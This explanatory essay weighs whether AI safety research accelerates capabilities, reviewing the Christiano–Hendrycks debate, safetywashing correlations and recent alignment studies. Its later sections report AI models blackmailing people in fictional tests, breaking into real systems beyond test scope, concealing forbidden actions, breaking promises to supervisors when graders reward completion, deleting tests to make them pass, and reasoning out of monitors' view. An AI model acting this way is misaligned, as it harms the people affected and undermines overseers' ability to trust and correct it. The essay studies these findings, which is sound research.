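# Does AI safety research speed up AI capabilities, and do AI developers get it for free?

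## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

AI safety research is research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. AI companies do some of it. Universities, non-profit organisations and independent researchers do much of the rest, and they mostly publish their findings, so the companies that build the most powerful systems can use them too. People in the field have argued for years about whether safety research helps those companies build stronger systems sooner, and so brings closer the dangers it is meant to prevent.

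In May 2024, a user called catubc posted *The case for stopping AI safety research* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. The short post makes three claims. The first is that safety researchers are still solving easy problems, and that patching today's obvious failures pushes later ones to where nobody can anticipate or fix them. The second is that capability developers get this research for free, though catubc guessed it to be worth millions to tens of millions of dollars. The third is that safety research speeds up capabilities. The post proposes stopping the research, or else taking it in-house.

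For the claim about speed, catubc gave no evidence, only the remark "I hope this is somewhat obvious to most." It isn't obvious, and whether it is true depends a good deal on what "safety research" and "capabilities" cover. Some readers of the post objected that the argument seemed to fit work on today's models, such as testing them or defending them against trick prompts, much better than theoretical work on systems that nobody has built yet.

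### The basic terms

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it at lower cost, for example by training the same model with half the computing power. Safety research includes studying how to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent when the request is disguised. An Astral Codex Ten essay, read out on the SSC Podcast, describes capabilities work as researching "bigger and better AI" and safety work as preventing AI from becoming dangerous, and criticizes the field for barely separating the two. It compares this to Exxon working on "fossil fuel capabilities" and Greenpeace on "fossil fuel safety" within the same social circle.

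*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides safety research into four areas ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential). Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring research helps people notice hazards, such as misuse or hidden functions in a model. Alignment research makes the model itself less hazardous. Systemic safety research deals with the wider setting, including malicious uses of AI.

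Alignment, in the broad sense, means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to make some failing tests pass, and it deletes the tests. The assistant may well have had the skill to fix the code, so this is a failure of alignment. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the word more narrowly, for work against hazards such as dishonesty and power-seeking. The broad sense complicates this debate because a system that does what its users intend is also a better product. The alignment tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a system aligned. The tax is negative when alignment makes the system more useful.

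Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. For example, a researcher might look for the pattern of internal activity that appears whenever a model produces a statement it represents as false. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the aim of the field's mechanistic branch as understanding the computational mechanisms that underlie neural networks' capabilities, so someone who wanted to improve those capabilities might read the results. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. One evaluation might check whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, and another whether it behaves differently when the prompt suggests that nobody is watching.

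In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, such as two summaries of the same article, and mark the one they prefer. Developers usually train a second model to predict those preferences, then train the first to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano led the invention of RLHF at OpenAI, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalls that language models seemed the most important place to study RLHF "and alignment more broadly". So he began it as safety research, though companies now use it to make products.

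### Capabilities externalities

In economics, an externality is an effect of a transaction on people who had no part in it. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for an increase in general capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect. They use "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and sequential decision-making.

They explain it with three imaginary models. A researcher starts with model A. Model B scores higher than A on some measure of safety but is otherwise no more capable. Model C scores higher than A on the same measure and is also more capable in general. A paper that reported only the safety measure would make B and C look equally good, but C is much less clearly an improvement, since extra capability can help or harm safety. The AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example that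 more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful answers but may also be better at deceiving people.

Advances in capabilities can also improve safety. For example, pretraining a model on a large, general body of data before training it for a particular job makes it more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness and monitoring. A safety score can therefore go up even if nobody is working on safety. For this reason, Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to improve safety by more than would have happened by default.

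Their example is anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs unlike those a model met in training. They plot image-recognition models by their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and by how well they detect anomalies. More accurate models tend to detect anomalies better, so a method that improves detection only by making a model more accurate moves it along the existing trend. To count as differential progress, a method has to make the model better at detecting anomalies than the trend predicts for its accuracy.

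In symbols (which are not theirs), let $c$ be a model's score on general capabilities, $s$ its score on a safety measure, and $f(c)$ the safety score that models of capability $c$ usually have. A method that adds $\Delta c$ and $\Delta s$ beats the default only if

$$\Delta s > f(c+\Delta c) - f(c).$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose each extra point of accuracy usually brings half a point of anomaly detection. A method that adds four points of accuracy and two of detection then does no more for safety than the accuracy gain usually would. A method that adds two points of detection without changing accuracy is a clear gain. A method that adds four points of accuracy and five of detection improves detection by three points more than expected, but it also has a capabilities externality of four points.

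Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest improving the balance between safety and capabilities, which they call a safety-capabilities ratio. They also offer a more cautious standard of avoiding general capabilities externalities altogether. That last method beats the default but fails the cautious standard. They ask researchers to measure the effect on the safety goal and the effect on something that tracks general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores.

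This is sensible, but the default in the plot is a trend across models that already exist. To know whether safety research speeds AI up, we need to compare against what would have happened without the research, including who else would have done it and when. A trick that every company would have found within a month can have a large externality on ImageNet and barely change when AI advances arrive. Christiano stresses this point, arguing that as time went on it became increasingly certain that somebody would have done RLHF anyway. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes him and disagrees, arguing that because few researchers work at the cutting edge of machine learning, one can't treat the field as an efficient market in which somebody always picks up a good idea promptly.

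### General ability, or anything that makes AI more valuable?

In January 2023, Christiano and Hendrycks argued about what counts as a capability in the comments under the LessWrong post *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. Christiano opened by saying it would be a bad idea to avoid all safety work that improves capabilities, such as robustness and RLHF. He thought people would give up realistic approaches to safety and get only small delays in return.

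Hendrycks replied that plenty of safety topics do not improve general capabilities. He listed most work on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool the model), transparency, anomaly detection, trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model) and, so far, honesty. Christiano agreed for some robustness research, but said that unreliability keeps companies from using machine learning in many applications, so any work that fixes this has externalities "in the sense of making ML products more valuable". He thought this applied even more strongly to honesty, and said that the externalities of interpretability were "often far from zero".

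Hendrycks answered that by general capabilities he meant broadly useful abilities, such as prediction, reasoning, planning, efficiency and data compression, rather than anything that makes a system more valuable. For vision, the main measure is ImageNet accuracy, because it correlates with performance on so many other tasks. Improving a model's adversarial robustness lowers its ImageNet accuracy, so under this definition robustness research doesn't advance general capabilities, even if a car manufacturer would pay a lot for it. But if robustness research ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, he said, many capabilities researchers would take it up and safety researchers should work on other things.

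Christiano complained about the broad definition. It seemed to him that people were using "capabilities" to mean "anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term", which he found fuzzy, and he thought the case for avoiding externalities was especially weak when the word meant that. Nearly all useful safety work has externalities under the broad definition, so a rule against them would forbid nearly all of it.

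Hendrycks's definition is broad enough to cover much of what RLHF trains, because his list of general capabilities includes helpfulness and executing clear instructions. RLHF therefore has capabilities externalities whichever definition one uses. The choice does matter for robustness, honesty and interpretability.

*When is AI safety research harmful* draws a related distinction between what a system can do and how well people can use it to get what they want. Safety work almost automatically raises capability in the second sense, because the people running a system presumably don't want it to cause a catastrophe. Since this result follows from the definition, it doesn't show how much AI has sped up.

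Christiano had a further objection, to the ratio itself. Compare a project that yields one unit of safety and no capabilities with a project that yields ten units of safety and one of capabilities. A ratio prefers the small project (one divided by zero is infinite, if it is anything), and Christiano thought the small project was worse. He would rather score research as

$$\text{safety progress} - X \times \text{acceleration},$$

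where acceleration is how much sooner powerful AI arrives because of the work, and $X$ is the rate at which one is willing to trade the two. This seems clearly better as a statement of what we care about. But Hendrycks's argument for avoiding externalities was mainly about how people decide. Researchers are uncertain, they compete, there is a lot of money in making models more capable, and they are good at persuading themselves that a particular capability will reduce risk down the line. A rule that they can check by measurement leaves less room for that.

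Truthfulness is a good test of the two definitions, because almost everyone wants it and Hendrycks and Mazeika split it into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Accuracy is getting the facts right. Calibration is having the right amount of confidence, so that about nine in ten of the answers a model gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct. Honesty is reporting what the model internally represents as true. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. A model that knows very little can be well calibrated if it usually reports low confidence. A model can honestly report a false belief, and an accurate model can still tell users what they hope to hear.

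Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty rather than accuracy, because raising accuracy advances general capabilities. Their advice makes sense if "capabilities" means general abilities, because a chatbot that starts to say "I'm not sure" where it used to bluff has learned no new facts about the world. But honesty research does advance capabilities if the word means commercial value. Christiano argued in the comments that confident false statements were a major roadblock to deploying AI, for instance at Google. Admitting uncertainty can let a company sell its chatbot to a hospital, even if the chatbot knows no more than before. Both sides could accept these facts and still disagree about whether honesty research has a capabilities externality.

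### Ways of speeding AI up

People can use different definitions, as long as they say which effect they mean. Safety research could speed AI up by making the models themselves better. This is the route that Hendrycks and Mazeika's measurements can detect. They point out that people prefer smarter models, so training a model on people's preferences across summarising, answering questions and writing code can amount to making it more intelligent in general.

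Safety research could also make products more useful. Useful products bring in customers and investors, whose money pays for larger models and more capabilities research. Benchmarks would not measure this effect, but Hendrycks's best example depends on it. He blamed an OpenAI alignment team's work on InstructGPT, a model trained with RLHF to follow instructions, for making ChatGPT arrive far earlier, which prompted Google to compete and brought billions of dollars into AI. Whatever InstructGPT did for general abilities, the competition and investment came from the product's popularity. On Christiano's account, the safety research made ChatGPT possible, but the excitement came largely from OpenAI's decision to offer it to everyone at its own expense. He noted that Anthropic had trained a very similar system and kept it for research.

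Safety work can also speed up capabilities by drawing attention and people to AI. Warnings that AI could become enormously powerful may attract investors and ambitious engineers, and people who enter the field to work on safety can end up working on capabilities. When the Astral Codex Ten essay appeared, two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, which it called the two biggest capabilities companies, so researchers could make that switch without changing employers. Hendrycks accepted that talk of existential risk might draw investment into AI, but he thought this was a poor reason to keep quiet because the same reasoning would rule out discussing the danger at all.

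catubc's post does not distinguish these routes, and they need different evidence. To show that a safety technique makes models better, one can train a model with and without it. To show that it brought in money or people, one needs a history of who invested or changed jobs, and some idea of what they would have done otherwise.

### What "for free" could mean

The claim that developers get safety research for free also has two readings. catubc meant that someone else, such as a charity or a university, pays for the work, the researchers publish it, and a company uses the result. The guess of millions to tens of millions of dollars only makes sense on this reading, and one would check it by looking at budgets and at what companies adopt.

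But "for free" could also mean that safety comes as a by-product of capability, without separate effort. Sam Altman came close to this view in the interview that set off the argument between Christiano and Hendrycks. He said that people talk about capabilities and alignment as if they were independent directions, but "they're almost the same thing", and that deep learning was "just gonna solve all of these problems". He added that progress on safety had also helped capabilities. Christiano objected that what matters is how safe a system is at a given level of capability, and that reaching that level sooner doesn't make it safer.

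The two readings are in tension. If making models more capable also makes them safer, companies have little need for outsiders' safety research, and the gift catubc describes is worth almost nothing. For the gift to be worth tens of millions of dollars, there must be safety problems that progress in capabilities would not have solved, or would have solved only at greater cost. Both readings could still be right about different problems. For instance, pretraining might make a model handle unusual inputs better, while its resistance to deliberate attacks still depended on someone funding the research.

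## Does safety research mostly solve easy problems?

catubc gave no examples of the easy problems that safety researchers are supposedly still solving. It also isn't clear what makes a problem easy. People in this debate use the word in at least three ways.

A problem may be easy because researchers can measure progress on it quickly. They change the training, run a test overnight and see whether the score has gone up. It may be easy because customers want a solution, so companies would pay for the work even if nobody worried about catastrophes. Or it may be easy because today's models already have the problem, so researchers can study it directly instead of guessing about systems much stronger than any that exist.

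Problems that are easy to measure are often also ones that today's models have and that customers would pay to have solved, but not always. It is quick to measure whether a chatbot refuses to help with nerve agents, but hardly any paying customer gets more out of the product when it refuses. Many companies would pay a lot for business advice that is sound rather than merely convincing, but it may take years to find out which kind a model gave. A problem that today's models have can also be very hard to measure. If a model behaves well only because it expects to be graded, its answers may look exactly like those of a trustworthy model.

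catubc's argument is mainly about problems in today's models. Someone can think that those are under control and still expect alignment to be very hard. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, takes this view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) and the discussion under it. He thought that current models were quite well aligned, but that the problem would probably get substantially harder. Overseers sometimes needed AI help to read a long record of a model's work, but only because the model had done so much, and not because any of it was beyond human understanding. One commenter replied that alignment is easier than people expected because they can fail at it many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. So part of the disagreement is about whether future failures will be small enough to learn from.

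### Would fixing the visible failures leave only invisible ones?

catubc expects repairs to today's models to push later failures "beyond our ability to understand and anticipate, let alone fix", and also suggests that without outside safety research, developers might have to answer to the public for harmful outcomes while these are still manageable.

This argument has some merit. Suppose a model has 100 faults and testers can detect 80 of them. Once they fix those 80, the tests miss every remaining fault, so a clean result gives no information about the other 20. But the tests missed those 20 before the repairs too, so fixing the rest hasn't made any fault harder to detect. One reader of the post made roughly this point, that a system can have both failures people understand and failures they don't.

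So the argument is missing a step. That step could be overconfidence. A company might see the clean result and give the model access to bank accounts, where a hidden fault does far more damage. Or the repair itself could hide a fault, for instance if training against lying teaches a model to lie only when nobody can check. How much overconfidence there is depends on companies and regulators. Researchers can test whether training hides faults, and some did in 2026.

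### Easy problems as steps towards hard ones

Thomas Kwa, replying to catubc, thought the burden of proof was on the critics. He wrote that people generally solve hard problems by solving related easy ones first, even when the technology later becomes much more powerful. He asked readers to imagine having to land rockets on barges before anyone had invented PID controllers and seen how they fail. (A PID controller is a simple feedback device that steers a machine according to how far off course it is, how the error has built up and how fast it is changing.) Christiano similarly defends work on RLHF as a basic problem to solve before the harder ones.

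Seth Herd agreed that research tends to make progress towards its goals, but he didn't think that was enough. Alignment has to be ready before somebody builds AI capable of taking over, so safety research must speed up alignment by more than it speeds up capabilities. To put this in symbols (not Herd's), let $T_A$ be the date by which people can align the powerful AI they actually build, and $T_C$ the date by which somebody builds AI that could take over. If some research brings the first date forward by $a$ and the second by $c$, alignment's lead becomes

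$$(T_C - c) - (T_A - a) = (T_C - T_A) + (a - c).$$

The research helps if $a$ is greater than $c$. Kwa's comparison with rockets gives a reason to think that $a$ is above zero, but it doesn't show whether $a$ is greater than $c$. Even a large improvement may not be enough for alignment to arrive in time. Research that brings alignment forward by two years and dangerous AI forward by two months improves the lead by 22 months, but if alignment was going to arrive ten years too late, it will still arrive more than eight years too late.

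Herd found it odd that nobody he knew had a specific explanation of how tuning and interpreting language models would lead to safe AI that is much more capable. He wanted a better plan but did not want to shut the research down.

The time limit is also a reason against working on the hardest problems. Another reader pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, had stopped funding technical research because its leaders thought the work couldn't produce results soon enough. Somebody else proposed concentrating on alignment problems that appear only in more powerful systems, since these take more thought and are worth less to companies in the near term. Someone replied by asking how people could work on problems without knowing what they are. Research on today's models at least lets people find out when they are wrong.

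### What researchers work on

A 2026 survey gives some idea of what safety researchers study. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety. The share of accepted papers in this class rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, especially fast between 2023 and 2024. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

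The model then gave each safety paper one of 17 subfields:

| Subfield | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work people struggle to check) | 164 | 7% |
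| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Agent foundations (theory of goal-directed systems) | 27 | 1% |
| Control (preventing harm even from a misaligned model) | 9 | 0.4% |
| Six others | 89 | 4% |

Robustness, red-teaming and safeguards account for a third of the papers. Much of this work deals with attacks that people can already carry out, and researchers can usually count how many succeed. Papers on scheming and control, which deal more directly with an AI working against its developers, are rare. This partly fits catubc's view.

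But a paper's title and abstract don't show how hard its problem is. The topic "interpretability" could cover both a paper that finds where a small network stores a fact and one that tries to catch a frontier model lying. An abstract doesn't show whether the method will still work on a model ten times as capable, and it usually doesn't show whether a company would have done the work anyway. The survey team considered scoring papers by their relevance to existential risk but decided against it because language models did it poorly and even human judgements could contradict each other.

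The survey also leaves out blog posts, company reports, workshop papers and preprints, where much safety research appears. Its count of nine papers on control may therefore reflect where people publish more than how many people work on control.

Research teams' own accounts of their plans are more direct evidence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The team now picks problems that it thinks directly affect whether powerful AI goes well, and checks its progress by experiment.

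Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move. Its long-term goal had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it now focuses more on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. So two leading teams have moved towards problems that are easier in the sense that they produce results sooner. Lindsey's reasons concerned safety, however. Models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody needed to find out why.

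### When does a fix carry over to other situations?

Anthropic's work on blackmail is a good test of catubc's argument, because blackmail by a chatbot is a highly visible failure. In 2025 the company's researchers put models into fictional dilemmas. In one, a model reads company emails and learns that an employee is about to decommission it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this largely to a gap in the training of Claude 4, Anthropic's models at the time. Nearly all of the training in good behaviour consisted of chats, with no examples of the model using tools to act on its own.

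The researchers tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The rate was initially 22 per cent. They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down very similar temptations, which only reduced the rate to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

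They got the same improvement from conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. These conversations look much less like the tests, since the AI has no temptation of its own to resist. They also needed only 3 million tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) of this data, compared with 85 million.

Kutasov and colleagues then ran a broader set of checks and found that training on imitations of the tests had reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in separate audits. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making the model behave much better. This is close to what catubc feared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

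But the advice conversations improved behaviour in the broader audit too, so fixing a visible failure doesn't have to hide the others. In another experiment, documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude (its statement of how the model should behave), together with stories about AIs acting well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although this material didn't resemble the tests either. The benefits of this approach lasted through later reinforcement learning.

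In its summary of *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people up to 96 per cent of the time in a test, and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on it. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on imitations of the test, so their scores mean less than those of later models, which had not.

This seems to support Kwa. Blackmail was a problem in current models, it was quick to measure, and customers don't want it, but working on it taught the researchers something about which kinds of training generalize. It is less clear how widely that lesson applies. Seven months later, in December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if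 other parts of its training reward cheating.

### Behaving well for the grader

When an automated grader scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning, the model might learn either to do what its developers want or to work out what the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.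 In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished at all costs. They used training because a capable model might disbelieve these claims in a prompt or recognise a test.

Then each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, on a task that it couldn't finish without the tool. For this test, the measure they set out in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, comes to

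$$\text{grader gap} = r_{\text{completion}} - r_{\text{honesty}},$$

where $r$ is how often the model breaks its promise and the subscript is what it has learned that the grader rewards. Early in training the rates were 40 and 24 per cent, a gap of 16 points. Late in training they were 87 and 9 per cent, a gap of 78 points. The late version was very honest or very dishonest depending on what it had learned about its grader.

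To check the method, they measured the gap in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. On a question of coding style, the gap rose from 33 points to 86, as one would expect.

o3 is an old model by now, and the versions in this experiment had no safety training, so the figures don't show how often the models people use break promises. They do show a problem that is present in today's technology and isn't easy in any other respect. The usual remedy for bad behaviour is to train against it. With a reward-seeking model, that may only teach it what graders look for in that situation, and it would then score well on alignment tests too. This is a way for a repair to hide a fault, as catubc's argument requires. But in o3 the tendency grew out of capabilities training, and it took safety research to measure it.

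### What is solved and what is still open

Anthropic can count the blackmail test as solved for its recent models, but the wider problem of getting a model to act within proper limits when it works on its own is only partly solved.

Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems four times during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had set up the test environment wrongly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a similar problem in Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations, according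 to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In all these tests the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

These failures could have been foreseen. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both problems in earlier reports on its models. So far, patching visible failures has left some other visible ones unfixed, though finding them can take work. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026 but was found only in August, because a first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

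Nobody can yet rule out serious misalignment that the tests miss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that such misalignment is very unlikely to pervade its models' behaviour, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models. It also lists reasons this might be wrong. For example, a model's abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale, or models might recognise tests more often than the company thinks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that reviews the report for security specialists, notes that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

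METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied only on the company's internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If limited capabilities are the main thing keeping the risk low, every advance in capabilities removes some of the protection, which makes Herd's worry about which date comes first more pressing.

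Overseeing models that do more of their reasoning out of sight is also an open problem. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Failures may be moving out of view here, as catubc predicted. But Lindsey links the change to models becoming more capable, not to anyone fixing visible failures. Stopping safety research would prevent this change only if it also slowed capabilities, and it would leave fewer people working on ways to look inside the models.

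## Does progress in capabilities bring safety with it?

If capabilities and alignment are "almost the same thing", as Altman put it, then stronger models ought to be safer even when nobody works on safety separately. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether scores on safety benchmarks rise with general ability. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Hendrycks was a co-author, and the study takes his rule that safety work should beat the default and applies it to benchmarks that researchers already use.

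### How to correlate safety with capability

The team began with twelve benchmarks of general ability, with tasks such as exam questions, school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They collected the scores of 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores wouldn't count for more than the others.

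Then they reduced each model's twelve scores to one. They could have taken an average, but they used principal component analysis, which gives more weight to the benchmarks that best tell models apart. If $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on benchmark $j$, its capabilities score is

$$c_i = \sum_j w_j B_{ij},$$

where the weights $w_j$ make the scores $c_i$ vary as much as possible between models, subject to $\sum_j w_j^2 = 1$. This one number captured about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct came top with 4.85, Llama-3 8B Instruct scored 1.10, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat came last with −7.56. All of these models are weak by today's standards.

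Finally, the team ran the same models on safety benchmarks, turned every score round so that higher meant safer, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between safety and capability. This compares the order of the models on the two measures. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For $n$ models without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

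where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks.

Five models from a later study, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), provide a small example. Capability here is the percentage of correct answers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Safety is a score on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful multi-step tasks.

| Model | GPQA | Rank | AgentHarm safety | Rank | $d^2$ |
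|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3-mini | 77.2 | 1 | 0.77 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.3 | 2 | 0.62 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1 | 3 | 0.61 | 4 | 1 |
| Nova Pro | 46.9 | 4 | 0.75 | 2 | 4 |
| Mistral Large | 44.0 | 5 | 0.24 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/120 = 0.7$. The more capable of these models tend to get better safety scores, but a correlation like this depends heavily on which models one includes and what the benchmark counts. Among the models for which Wang and colleagues give both scores, the correlation is exactly 1 for the six from OpenAI, exactly −1 for the three Llama models, and about 0.1 for all 18 together. The smallest Llama model got the best safety score of all, perhaps partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

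### What rose, what didn't and what got worse

These are some of the correlations that Ren and colleagues found among chat models:

| Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---:|
| QuALITY (questions about long texts, used in research on scalable oversight) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS (recognising everyday moral considerations) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench (giving answers of the kind people prefer) | 0.79 |
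| Discrim-Eval (treating groups of people equally) | 0.33 |
| Calibration error on MMLU, a broad exam (compared with accuracy on the same exam) | 0.20 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI (behaving ethically in text adventures) | −0.50 |
| Avoiding sycophancy (repeating the user's opinion back) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capabilities benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.68 on average, which gives a reference point for a high correlation. The paper treats anything below 0.4 as low. Around half of the safety benchmarks examined correlated highly with capabilities.

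A high correlation could mean that a safety property improves as models get stronger, or that the benchmark is measuring capability instead. TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular myths. A model that knows more gets more of them right without necessarily being more honest. So a rising score on TruthfulQA is poor evidence that models become more honest as they become more capable.

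How closely calibration tracks capabilities depends heavily on how calibration is measured. Suppose one model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and another 90 per cent, and each always reports confidence equal to its accuracy. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds a model's calibration error to a second term, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the answer is right. The first model gets 0.24 and the second 0.09, so the second looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Among the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, but the correlation was only 0.20 for calibration error alone.

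The negative correlations also mean different things. The biological weapons benchmark counts correct answers as unsafe, so stronger models are almost certain to do worse on it. The sycophancy result can't be explained this way. A stronger model could disagree with its user more often, but the stronger models in this sample disagreed less often.

Ren and colleagues conclude that progress in capabilities doesn't improve every aspect of safety, and that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capabilities alone won't solve. This advice is reasonable but incomplete, because following it requires knowing which problems those are, and a correlation across past models may be a poor guide.

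### Did capability cause the improvement?

The main objection to the method is that newer models are usually both more capable and more heavily trained for safety. If companies put more work into safety with each release, safety scores will rise along with capability even if capability contributes nothing to them. Later safety training could also reverse a correlation. For instance, the −0.88 in the table could turn positive if companies began removing knowledge of dangerous biology from the strongest models. Ren and colleagues accept that people will need to recalculate the correlations as training methods change.

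The base models offer a partial check, since they haven't been trained as assistants. Among them, the correlation with capabilities was still 0.70 for TruthfulQA. For avoiding sycophancy it was −0.66, almost the same as among chat models. Safety training therefore can't account for most of either result.

Assistant training seems to matter much more for jailbreaks. The correlation between capability and resisting the human-written jailbreaks was −0.79 among base models, compared with −0.31 among chat models. A plausible explanation is that stronger base models are better at supplying whatever harmful content someone asks for, and that assistant training offsets much of this. The weak correlation among chat models could then hide two strong, opposing effects, so it doesn't show that developers could drop the safety training and see little change.

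### Newer models

Wang and colleagues looked for the same kind of correlation in later models. Among 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, capability had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and of 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they expanded the set to about 40 models, the correlations became −0.16 and 0.34. They couldn't rule out chance as the cause of either change. Comparing only models from the same developer, they found average correlations of −0.14 and 0.26. Models of similar capability from different developers often differed a lot in safety.

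*PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between how highly users rated a model and how safely it behaved. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that operate computers, found a clearer benefit. Models that were better at following instructions were generally safer, especially proprietary ones. But the paper attributes this to the companies' safety tuning as well as to stronger reasoning, so the benefit may not come from capabilities alone.

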